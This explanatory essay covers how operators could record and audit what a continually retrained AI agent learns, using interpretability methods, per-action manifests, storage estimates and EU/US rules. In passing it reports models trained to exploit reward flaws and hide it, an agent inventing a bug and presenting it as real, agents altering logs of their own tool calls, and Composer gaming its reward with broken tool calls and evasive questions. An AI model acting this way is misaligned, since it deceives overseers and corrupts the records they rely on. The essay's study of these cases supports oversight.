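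With subliminal learning, even a careful reader of the training data would not know what to test. Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sequences containing only numbers, written by another model that had a preference for cats. The trained model developed the same preference. They did not see this when the two models had different starting points, which suggests that the numbers carry patterns specific to one model rather than a coded message about cats. The effect may be hard to reproduce. Minder and colleagues looked for an open model to study and found only one that reliably showed the preference.

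### Comparing activations

Researchers can also look inside the model. When a network processes a text, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Unlike parameters, activations are different for every input. Comparing a model's internals before and after training is called model diffing, and Minder and colleagues do it as follows:

1. They run 10,000 random web texts through the original model and the fine-tuned one.
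2. At the middle layer, they subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, for each of the first five tokens.
3. They average these differences over all the texts.
4. They insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model name the words closest to it.
5. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.

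Although the web texts were unrelated to the training, the differences often revealed it. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, step 4 produced words such as "culinary". For the model trained on numbers, it produced "cat". With the difference added, that model answered a request for a joke about a barista with something about cat coffee.

To measure how informative these results were, the researchers gave them to the GPT-5 agent. With five prompts of its own, the agent now identified the broad topic for 91% of the 33 models and gave a detailed description for 30%. With no prompts, it identified the topic for 82% and gave a detailed description for 24%.

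They also tested whether the difference the method finds affects the models' predictions. While a fine-tuned model processed a text, they replaced the part of its activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This made the models worse at predicting their own training data, but it made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers conclude that the difference is a form of overfitting. Every training example had something in common, such as being about cakes, so the model could improve its predictions on them by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text.

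This explanation suggests that the method would work less well for the nightly assistant, whose ratings come from many travellers with different complaints. The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed in even one ordinary text for every ten training examples. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. Yet two of the three models in this test still learned most of the false facts, so a model can learn something without leaving a trace that this method can read. The researchers also found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

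The method also describes the subject of the training, not what the model now knows. Finding out that a model was trained on cake recipes is useful when its origin is unknown, but an operator who has the ratings already knows what they were about.

### Reading concepts from activations

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method for reading what a model has in mind at a particular moment. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a set of activations h, they calculate

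word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the step the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations dispose the model to use, now or later.

For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this concept, they replaced the direction for "spider" in the activations with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

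For these questions the method meets all three requirements quite well. The unit is a word, the lens reads it, and the swap shows that the answer depends on it. But other experiments in the paper show that the lens can read information the model does not use and miss information that it does.

In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in all three cases, including the last, in which the model wasn't relying on what the lens showed.

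Another experiment had the opposite result. The model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in roughly the right places, which requires some measure of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked how long a line was or asked another question that required the number.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the part of the activations they can read is needed for reporting and flexible reasoning, but that practised, automatic operations bypass it. Anthropic's summary of the work includes recalling simple facts among these operations, but the paper's own tests show a less clear boundary. Suppressing the readable part hardly affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about facts, but made it much worse at answering trivia questions in its own words. The researchers say they can't yet predict which tasks will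 need the readable part, and warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not show up in it. A preference for refundable rooms that the assistant has built up over months of training might not show up either.

The lens reads a single moment, so researchers have to compare checkpoints on the same prompts to find an effect of training. Gurnee and colleagues did this with four versions of MacDiarmid and colleagues' coding model: an ordinary version, one trained on documents that describe ways to cheat, one that had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and one that had also had safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" near the top of the lens's list. These words were almost absent for the ordinary version, already common after training on the documents alone, more common after reinforcement learning, and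 less common after safety training. This comes close to the record that the operator wants, but it describes whole stages of training instead of single experiences, and the researchers had to decide in advance which words to count. On prompts that didn't involve code, the lens showed nothing unusual at any stage.

Another experiment started with a change in behaviour and then tested whether the concepts that had appeared caused it. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful, principled answers when somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it on 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. They asked the model only to summarise its progress, not to reflect. A second model graded each summary from 0, for admitting the invention, to 1, for presenting the bug as real.

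| Version of Haiku 4.5 | Average dishonesty score |
|---|---|
| Before the training | 0.25 |
| After the training | 0.07 |
| After the training, with 176 concepts removed | 0.22 |
| Before the training, with the same concepts removed | 0.25 |

The 176 concepts were words such as "ethical" and "honestly" that the lens showed more often after the training. Removing them undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model. An investigator could reasonably record that the training made the model more likely to represent concepts such as honesty in this situation, and that this made its summaries more honest. In a second test, with deceptive instructions, removing the concepts undid only part of the improvement, so the training must also have had effects that these words didn't capture.

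### Asking the model what changed

An operator could also ask the assistant. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuned models can describe behaviours they have learned without being trained to report on themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this ability as unreliable. Goel and colleagues asked their models with hidden topics, "What topic were you trained on?", and the answers for Qwen3-4B scored only 1.21 out of 5.

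Goel and colleagues therefore trained the ability, using 4,760 versions of a model, each with a different hidden topic. They kept 100 versions for testing and used the rest to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, so that a version with the adapter attached would name its own topic. When they attached the adapter to the 100 test versions and asked the same question, the score rose to 4.76. It stayed above 4.5 when the hidden behaviour depended on an invisible character somewhere in the message instead of a code, even though the training had not included such cases.

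A second adapter learned to summarise news. Each version of the model had trained on 100 invented stories about one event, and the adapter had to give the headline, which none of the stories contained. It also did this well, but neither adapter worked on the other's task.

| What the researchers attached to Qwen3-4B | Score for hidden topics | Score for headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
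| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Nothing | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The researchers think that larger and more varied training data would help. For now, an operator can use such an adapter only for kinds of change that somebody has already thought of and produced thousands of examples of, which would have excluded emergent misalignment before 2025.

The adapters also couldn't identify what triggers a behaviour. The researchers trained one to report the code that activates the hidden topic, and it got none of 100 right for any of the five models they tried. They suggest that identifying a trigger is harder than identifying the behaviour it activates. The missing condition matters a great deal for a provenance record, because an assistant that "prefers refundable rooms" will usually make different bookings from one that "prefers refundable rooms when the traveller mentions children".

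A model that can describe changes to itself may also describe some that didn't happen. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* reports that some developers add another round of training to reduce these false descriptions. An adapter also alters the model whose changes it is supposed to describe, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the two could interfere with each other. *Introspection Adapters* leaves open whether its method gives models real access to facts about themselves. An operator should treat a model's account of what it has learned, like its stated reasons for a single action, as a suggestion of what to test.

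### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

If researchers knew where a model stores a particular fact, they could watch that place for changes instead of relying on the model's own account. In 2022, Meng and colleagues seemed to have found such places. They gave a model a scrambled question, restored its activations one layer at a time, and looked for the layers that brought back the right answer. These appeared to be a few layers in the middle of the network, and changing the parameters there could make the model give a different answer, such as placing a famous building in another city.

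In 2023, Hase and colleagues checked whether the first finding explained the second. They edited facts at many layers and compared the success of each edit with the restoration test's result for that layer. The test results were almost no use for predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. So a successful edit isn't evidence that the fact was stored in the edited parameters, and a recorder that monitored only the supposed location could miss a change made elsewhere.

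Later experiments support this. Sun and colleagues discarded the largest parameter changes each time a model learned from one of their texts. The model still learned the text, but it applied the key word to unrelated subjects much less. This method and another that adds to the text reduced such priming by 50% to 95%. Someone looking for the new fact among the largest parameter changes would have been examining changes that the model didn't need in order to learn the text.

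Gurnee and colleagues found a similar mismatch in activations. For questions like the one about the spider, they built a representation of the unstated step without using their lens, then split it into the part that the lens can read and the part that it can't. The readable part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation in the representation. Swapping it changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest of the representation did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also kept the concept from re-entering the readable part at later layers. Most of the information about the concept was therefore in the part that had little direct influence on the answer.

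### Does knowledge come in units?

Each of these methods takes its units from outside the model. Goel and colleagues chose the topics, the Jacobian lens uses the words in the model's vocabulary, and a tester decides which behaviours to count. We do not yet know whether better tools will find units that belong to the model itself.

There is good reason to be optimistic, because researchers can move a concept around in a network as a single piece. That would be surprising if concepts were just a convenient way for people to describe the network. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the right answer for China each time, although each question used the country in a different way. Across 16 types of question, about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192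 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

Some effects of training also seem simpler in a model's internals than in its behaviour. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* reports that adding one fixed vector to a model's activations can reproduce the whole effect of the fine-tuning it studied. If personas explain emergent misalignment, many unexpected changes in behaviour could likewise come from one internal change, which a recorder might be able to name.

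Tools for examining a model's internal knowledge are improving too. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this aim. On ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?", the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". An older method, applied to the same model at the same points, showed neither. A method may therefore fail to find a unit of knowledge that the model does contain.

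The first objection is that a list of words is an incomplete record. The lens shows "prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, as two separate words, and it may miss a concept that no single word expresses. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that their method treats a model's thoughts as a collection of concepts and does not show how they fit together. The sentences "the Alfama hotel is quieter than the Baixa hotel" and "the Baixa hotel is quieter than the Alfama hotel" contain the same concepts, but an assistant would make different bookings depending on which one it learned.

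A tendency with one name may also have several separate representations inside the network. The study of self-awareness found that the representations behind it were specific to each subject. An assistant that prefers refundable hotel rooms and refundable train tickets might have one preference or two, and anyone recording the effect of a night's training would need to know which before they could say whether the preference had changed.

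A deeper objection is that words like "knows" and "tends to" may not refer to parts of a mind. When we call someone cautious, we are summing up how they behave in many situations, and we don't expect to find their caution in one place in the brain. If an assistant's preference for refundable rooms is like this, researchers could fully explain every booking it makes without finding anything that corresponds to the preference. Minder and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both note from earlier research that training often adjusts abilities a model already has instead of adding new ones. In that case, even "the assistant has learned K" may be the wrong description, because training changed how readily the assistant acts on something it had already learned.

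The experiments support the optimists more strongly on concepts a model is using at a given moment than on what it has learned over time. The lens can read "spider" in the activations while the model answers a question about spiders. At other times, the model's knowledge of spiders is stored in its parameters, and the lens shows it only when a prompt brings it up. Even a perfect lens would have this limit. To record what a night of training had taught the assistant, the operator would still have to choose the prompts, and could miss the 1 in 1,000 on which the assistant's behaviour had changed.

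## What should be recorded for an agent that keeps changing, and who can check it?

An operator can't yet write down what the Lisbon assistant learned from a night of training, but they can keep the information needed to investigate it later. For each action, the record identifies the exact model, memory, settings and tools in use, and for each update, it contains the inputs and the agent's state before and after. With this information, an investigator can restore the assistant that made a particular booking, test it under other conditions, and trace its history back through each update.

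### A trading system with a missing link

Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, describe what happens without the first kind of entry. They run QuantPits, which recommends Chinese shares, and trade on its advice with their own money. AI agents made most of its code changes, but only on instructions from a human operator, who supervised what went live.

From October 2025 to September 2026, the account gained 11.1% while the CSI 300, an index of Chinese shares, fell 6.1%. Within that year, the account lost 14.8% from March to June, when the index rose, and gained 15.2% from July to September, when the index fell. An obvious explanation is that the model did badly in a market that didn't suit it and recovered when conditions changed.

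That explanation assumes there was one model throughout. Between March and June, the developers changed how the system loaded its predictions, how it combined predictions from several models, and some of its training settings. Their records give a date for each change but don't show when it went live or which version produced which recommendation.

For example, on 30 March the developers changed where the program looked up saved predictions. Suppose the archive contains a recommendation from April and its result, but nothing about which lookup the program used. One history with the old lookup and another with the new one would both fit the archive. Liu and Chen say that an archive settles a claim C only if

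C(h₁) = C(h₂) for all histories h₁ and h₂ that fit the archive

The claim "this recommendation used the new lookup" fails this test because it is true in one history and false in the other. A note saved during the run could show whether it is true. But the note would not show that the other lookup would have avoided a loss, and nobody can rerun the stock market to check.

Liu and Chen could make only rough comparisons. If the account had stopped trading on 2 March and kept its shares, it would have lost 16.7% by the end of June, slightly more than the 15.5% it actually lost. If it had stopped on 1 April, it would have lost 7.3% instead of 12.0%. So trading seems to have reduced the loss slightly when measured from 2 March but increased it when measured from 1 April, and neither comparison shows which part of the system was responsible.

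### The per-action manifest

To prevent this problem, Liu and Chen propose saving a manifest with every action. The manifest lists identifiers for everything that went into the action. They designed it for trades, but each group of items in it has an equivalent for a language-model agent.

| Group | For a trade | For the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the market data became available and when the trade was due | When the request, exchange rate and offers arrived |
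| Procedure | Versions of the code, settings and prediction loader | Versions of the software, instructions and tools, and the model's temperature |
| Model state | The models in use, with their training mode and cut-off date | Fingerprints of the checkpoint and the memory |
| Decision context | The shares considered, the predictions and the final ranking | The two offers, any notes retrieved and the model's full response |
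| Path to the action | Suggested orders, human changes, actual orders and fees | The booking call, any change by staff and the hotel's confirmation |

The tools that capture single runs already collect much of this. The most important thing QuantPits lacked was a link from each recommendation to the run that produced it, and from that run to fixed copies of the code, settings, model and inputs. A manifest that lists the model as "latest" no longer identifies the model that ran once there is an update. A fingerprint can confirm that a file is the right one, but it can't recreate the file if the operator has deleted it.

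The manifest also separates what the system recommended from what happened. The QuantPits operator sometimes bought a different share because the recommended one wasn't available. The record should also show whether a proposed change was made. In June, a language model that reviewed the system suggested changing a date setting to move the training period. The setting didn't control that period in the mode the system was using, and a later note records that the developers skipped the suggestion. Without that note, an investigator might have thought the training period had changed.

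Liu and Chen warn that a schema with a place for all this information doesn't show that the archive is complete. The limited run records they found for QuantPits included six of full trading cycles, only one of which was marked complete. They want a manifest to mark missing items as missing, so that nobody later fills the gap with whatever version is current.

Update records allow a simple check for gaps. The state after one update should have the same fingerprint as the state before the next. If Tuesday's training started from a model that doesn't match the one Monday's training produced, the record is missing at least one change. This check can't detect a missing update at the end of the chain or show that the assistant used the recorded model for a booking.

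The manifest is still a proposal, and Liu and Chen haven't tested whether it improves diagnosis. Even a perfect manifest would identify what ran but not show why the agent chose as it did.

### Updates every few hours

Some companies already retrain models on their customers' reactions several times a day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with Composer, a model that writes and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe the cycle:

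1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's parameters.
4. It tests the new checkpoint for signs that it has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, has changed even faster. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day at the time, which averages to at least 25 million every hour and a half.

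The time of an action may not be enough to identify the model behind it. Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving different versions to different users over the same period. Two users could therefore get answers from different models at the same moment, so the record has to identify the checkpoint for each action.

An update record also needs more than the training data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of Tab's reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

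0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%. If Cursor changed the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the same user reactions would train the model to show fewer suggestions. Someone with the data but not the reward rule could not explain the change.

A year of results may describe one procedure or several, depending on who decided on the changes and when. Liu and Chen distinguish three cases. A frozen instance keeps the same procedure and model. A pre-specified adaptive procedure changes its model by rules fixed in advance, so its results can count as one continuous record of the procedure. In ad-hoc development, people change the rules as they go, and each change starts a new record. If the Lisbon operator fixes the nightly training rules in January and leaves them alone, the year's bookings show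 how well those rules work. But if the operator rewrites the reward in June because travellers are complaining, the bookings before and after the rewrite belong to different procedures.

Some of a model's history may also be missing from the operator's records. Cursor built later versions of Composer on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor's first update record for those versions would have to start from a checkpoint that Moonshot trained.

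### Storage costs

Suppose an agent's model has 7 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, so a checkpoint takes up 14 GB. If the operator saves a checkpoint after each update, and updates happen every five hours, the checkpoints would take up about 67 GB a day, or 25 TB a year. That fits on a few large hard drives.

The operator could instead save the training data, their order and the random seeds, and recreate a checkpoint when needed. The order and seeds take very little space. The table assumes 4 bytes for each token and for each running average that the Adam optimiser keeps.

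| What the operator saves | Per update | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 14 GB | 25 TB |
| Parameters and Adam's two averages | 70 GB | 123 TB |
| Training data, 2 billion tokens per update | 8 GB | 14 TB |
| Training data, 10 million tokens per update | 0.04 GB | 0.07 TB |

For a small service like the Lisbon assistant, saving the data takes far less space than saving the parameters. The difference is much smaller for a system that learns from billions of tokens in each cycle, and above 3.5 billion tokens the data take up more space.

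Recreating a checkpoint also takes time. An operator who kept only January's starting checkpoint would have to repeat about 720 updates to recreate the model from the end of May, and might still not get exactly the same parameters on different hardware. Saving the full training state once a week would mean repeating at most 33 updates, and would add less than 4 TB of storage a year.

An operator could save every released checkpoint, all the training data and a full state each week, so that investigators can both test old versions and rerun the training without a particular rating. At 2 billion tokens per update, this would take up about 42 TB a year. The storage needed for a model of this size doesn't justify keeping no record. Storage is a more serious problem for a model with a trillion parameters, whose checkpoints alone would take up 3.5 petabytes a year, 140 times as much as the smaller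 model's. The training data may also include customers' private messages or code, which the operator may have to delete.

For a busy service, the manifests can take up more space than the models. At 400 million requests a day, one 1,000-byte manifest per request would add up to 146 TB a year. But millions of requests share the same checkpoint, code and settings, so the operator can store those details once and give each request a short reference to them.

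### Corroboration, independent storage and signatures

So far, the operator has written the whole record, and an operator whose assistant has done something wrong may want to change that record. The second phase of AgentPrIMe, the design method by Miles and colleagues, has three safeguards against agents and companies that might lie.

The first way to check a record is to corroborate it. Every message passes between two agents, and if both record it, each record can confirm the other. For example, the assistant's record of booking the 140-euro room matches a booking in the hotel's records. An outsider can also search the hotel's records for bookings that the assistant left out of its own.

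Corroboration fails if the same untrusted company owns both agents. For example, a shop that seems reliable may use an unethical supplier, and the buyer can check only the shop's side. Miles and colleagues suggest routing messages inside such a company through an agent that the user trusts, which keeps copies of them.

The second safeguard is to keep the records in a store run by a third party, which ensures that nobody can alter or delete them. Miles and colleagues recommend this even when everyone trusts the agents. The third is for each agent to sign its assertions, so that nobody can invent a false record and attribute it to someone else. Neither safeguard stops an agent from recording something false, but the signature shows which agent did it.

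The software surrounding a learning agent, rather than the agent itself, should hold the key that signs its records. In the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents altered the record of their own tool calls. With the signing key, an agent could make such changes look genuine.

These safeguards work much better for messages than for anything inside an agent.

| Claim about the Lisbon booking | Who else could confirm it |
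|---|---|
| The search returned two offers | The company that runs the hotel database |
| The assistant booked the 140-euro room | The hotel |
| Tuesday's checkpoint made the choice | The company that hosts the model, if it isn't the operator |
| Monday night's training used a certain traveller's rating | The traveller can confirm the rating, but not that the training used it |
| The cancellation terms led to the choice | Nobody |

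Miles and colleagues admit that only the agent knows whether a particular goal caused its action, so no other agent can corroborate the agent's account. If the agent is a trained model, it may not know either.

Independent storage can partly make up for this. If the operator has to deposit a fingerprint of each checkpoint with a third party before using it, an auditor who later receives a checkpoint can verify that it matches a deposited fingerprint, then use altered replay to test whether the cancellation terms made a difference. The auditor still has to trust the operator about which checkpoint made the booking. Rerunning the request may not help much. If Monday's model books the refundable room in 61 of 200 tests and Tuesday's in 118, a refundable booking is only about twice as likely to have come from Tuesday's.

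### Do actions matter more than intent?

Miles and colleagues don't consider the problem of internal causes critical, because they expect users will usually care more about what an agent did than what it intended.

This is reasonable for a single booking, since the traveller wants a suitable room at a fair price and may not care why the assistant picked it. It is also reasonable for an agent with a fixed design, because the same rule will apply next time and users can infer a lot about its future actions from a good record of past ones. But after an update, the assistant may respond differently to the same request. Its past actions are then a weaker guide, so users who want to know whether they can still trust it have more reason to ask why it acted as it did.

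When Cursor trained Composer, the training program discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. In a log, each of these calls would look like an ordinary mistake. The training data would not explain them either, because the program had thrown those examples out. An update record therefore has to include the rule for discarding examples, and preferably the discarded examples too. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

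In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A single question looks the same whether the user's request was unclear or the model was avoiding a risk. Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits, then changed the reward.

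The second case partly supports Miles and colleagues, because the developers found the problem by counting actions. But before they could fix it, they had to know why the model was asking so many questions, and the reason was in the reward rule. An operator can write that rule down and an outsider can read it, unlike the model's intent. However, both explanations come from Cursor, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how often the broken calls occurred before or after the fix. An outsider would need the update records to check either explanation.

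### Planned changes in EU and US law

The EU's AI Act treats planned and unplanned changes differently, much as Liu and Chen do. The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, law enforcement or medical devices, so they would not normally cover an assistant that only books hotels.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. When a system keeps learning after its release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the first assessment must have covered them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple,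 Booking.com and Microsoft, says that the changes must also stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. It notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider who describes a wide range of future changes may need fewer new assessments later.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and monitor its operation. An update that changes how a system behaves is presumably such an event.

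The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. According to the law firm Cooley, it came into force on 27 July 2026. Article 12 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law, such as medical devices. The new dates apply only to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, so they don't cover Article 43, which is in the fifth. But an assessment checks a system against requirements in the second section, so Article 43(4) will probably matter little until those requirements apply.

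Systems already on the market on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It isn't obvious whether hundreds of small training updates would count together as a significant change in design.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

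These rules determine when a provider needs fresh approval, but they don't ensure that anyone can later find out why a system made a particular decision. Neither Article 12 nor Article 43(4) explicitly requires a provider to keep each checkpoint, record which one made each decision, or work out how any piece of training data affected the system. An investigator needs to know which changes took place, and a plan describes only the changes the provider expects.

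A planned change to one system can also affect another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it under an approved plan to improve its accuracy for elderly patients. The second system then receives estimates unlike those its provider tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. The second system's records would show no change. To explain a missed alert, an investigator would also need to know which version of the first system was in use, so a manifest should identify every system that supplied an input.

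In another of CERRE's examples, a company regularly retrains a system that ranks job applicants, using the previous twelve months of applications, and the system's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Suppose an applicant rejected in March complains of discrimination in September. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that protect people from discrimination can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the market, which can request whatever the company has kept. If the company has overwritten March's model, nobody can test whether that model would have ranked the same application higher with a different name or age.
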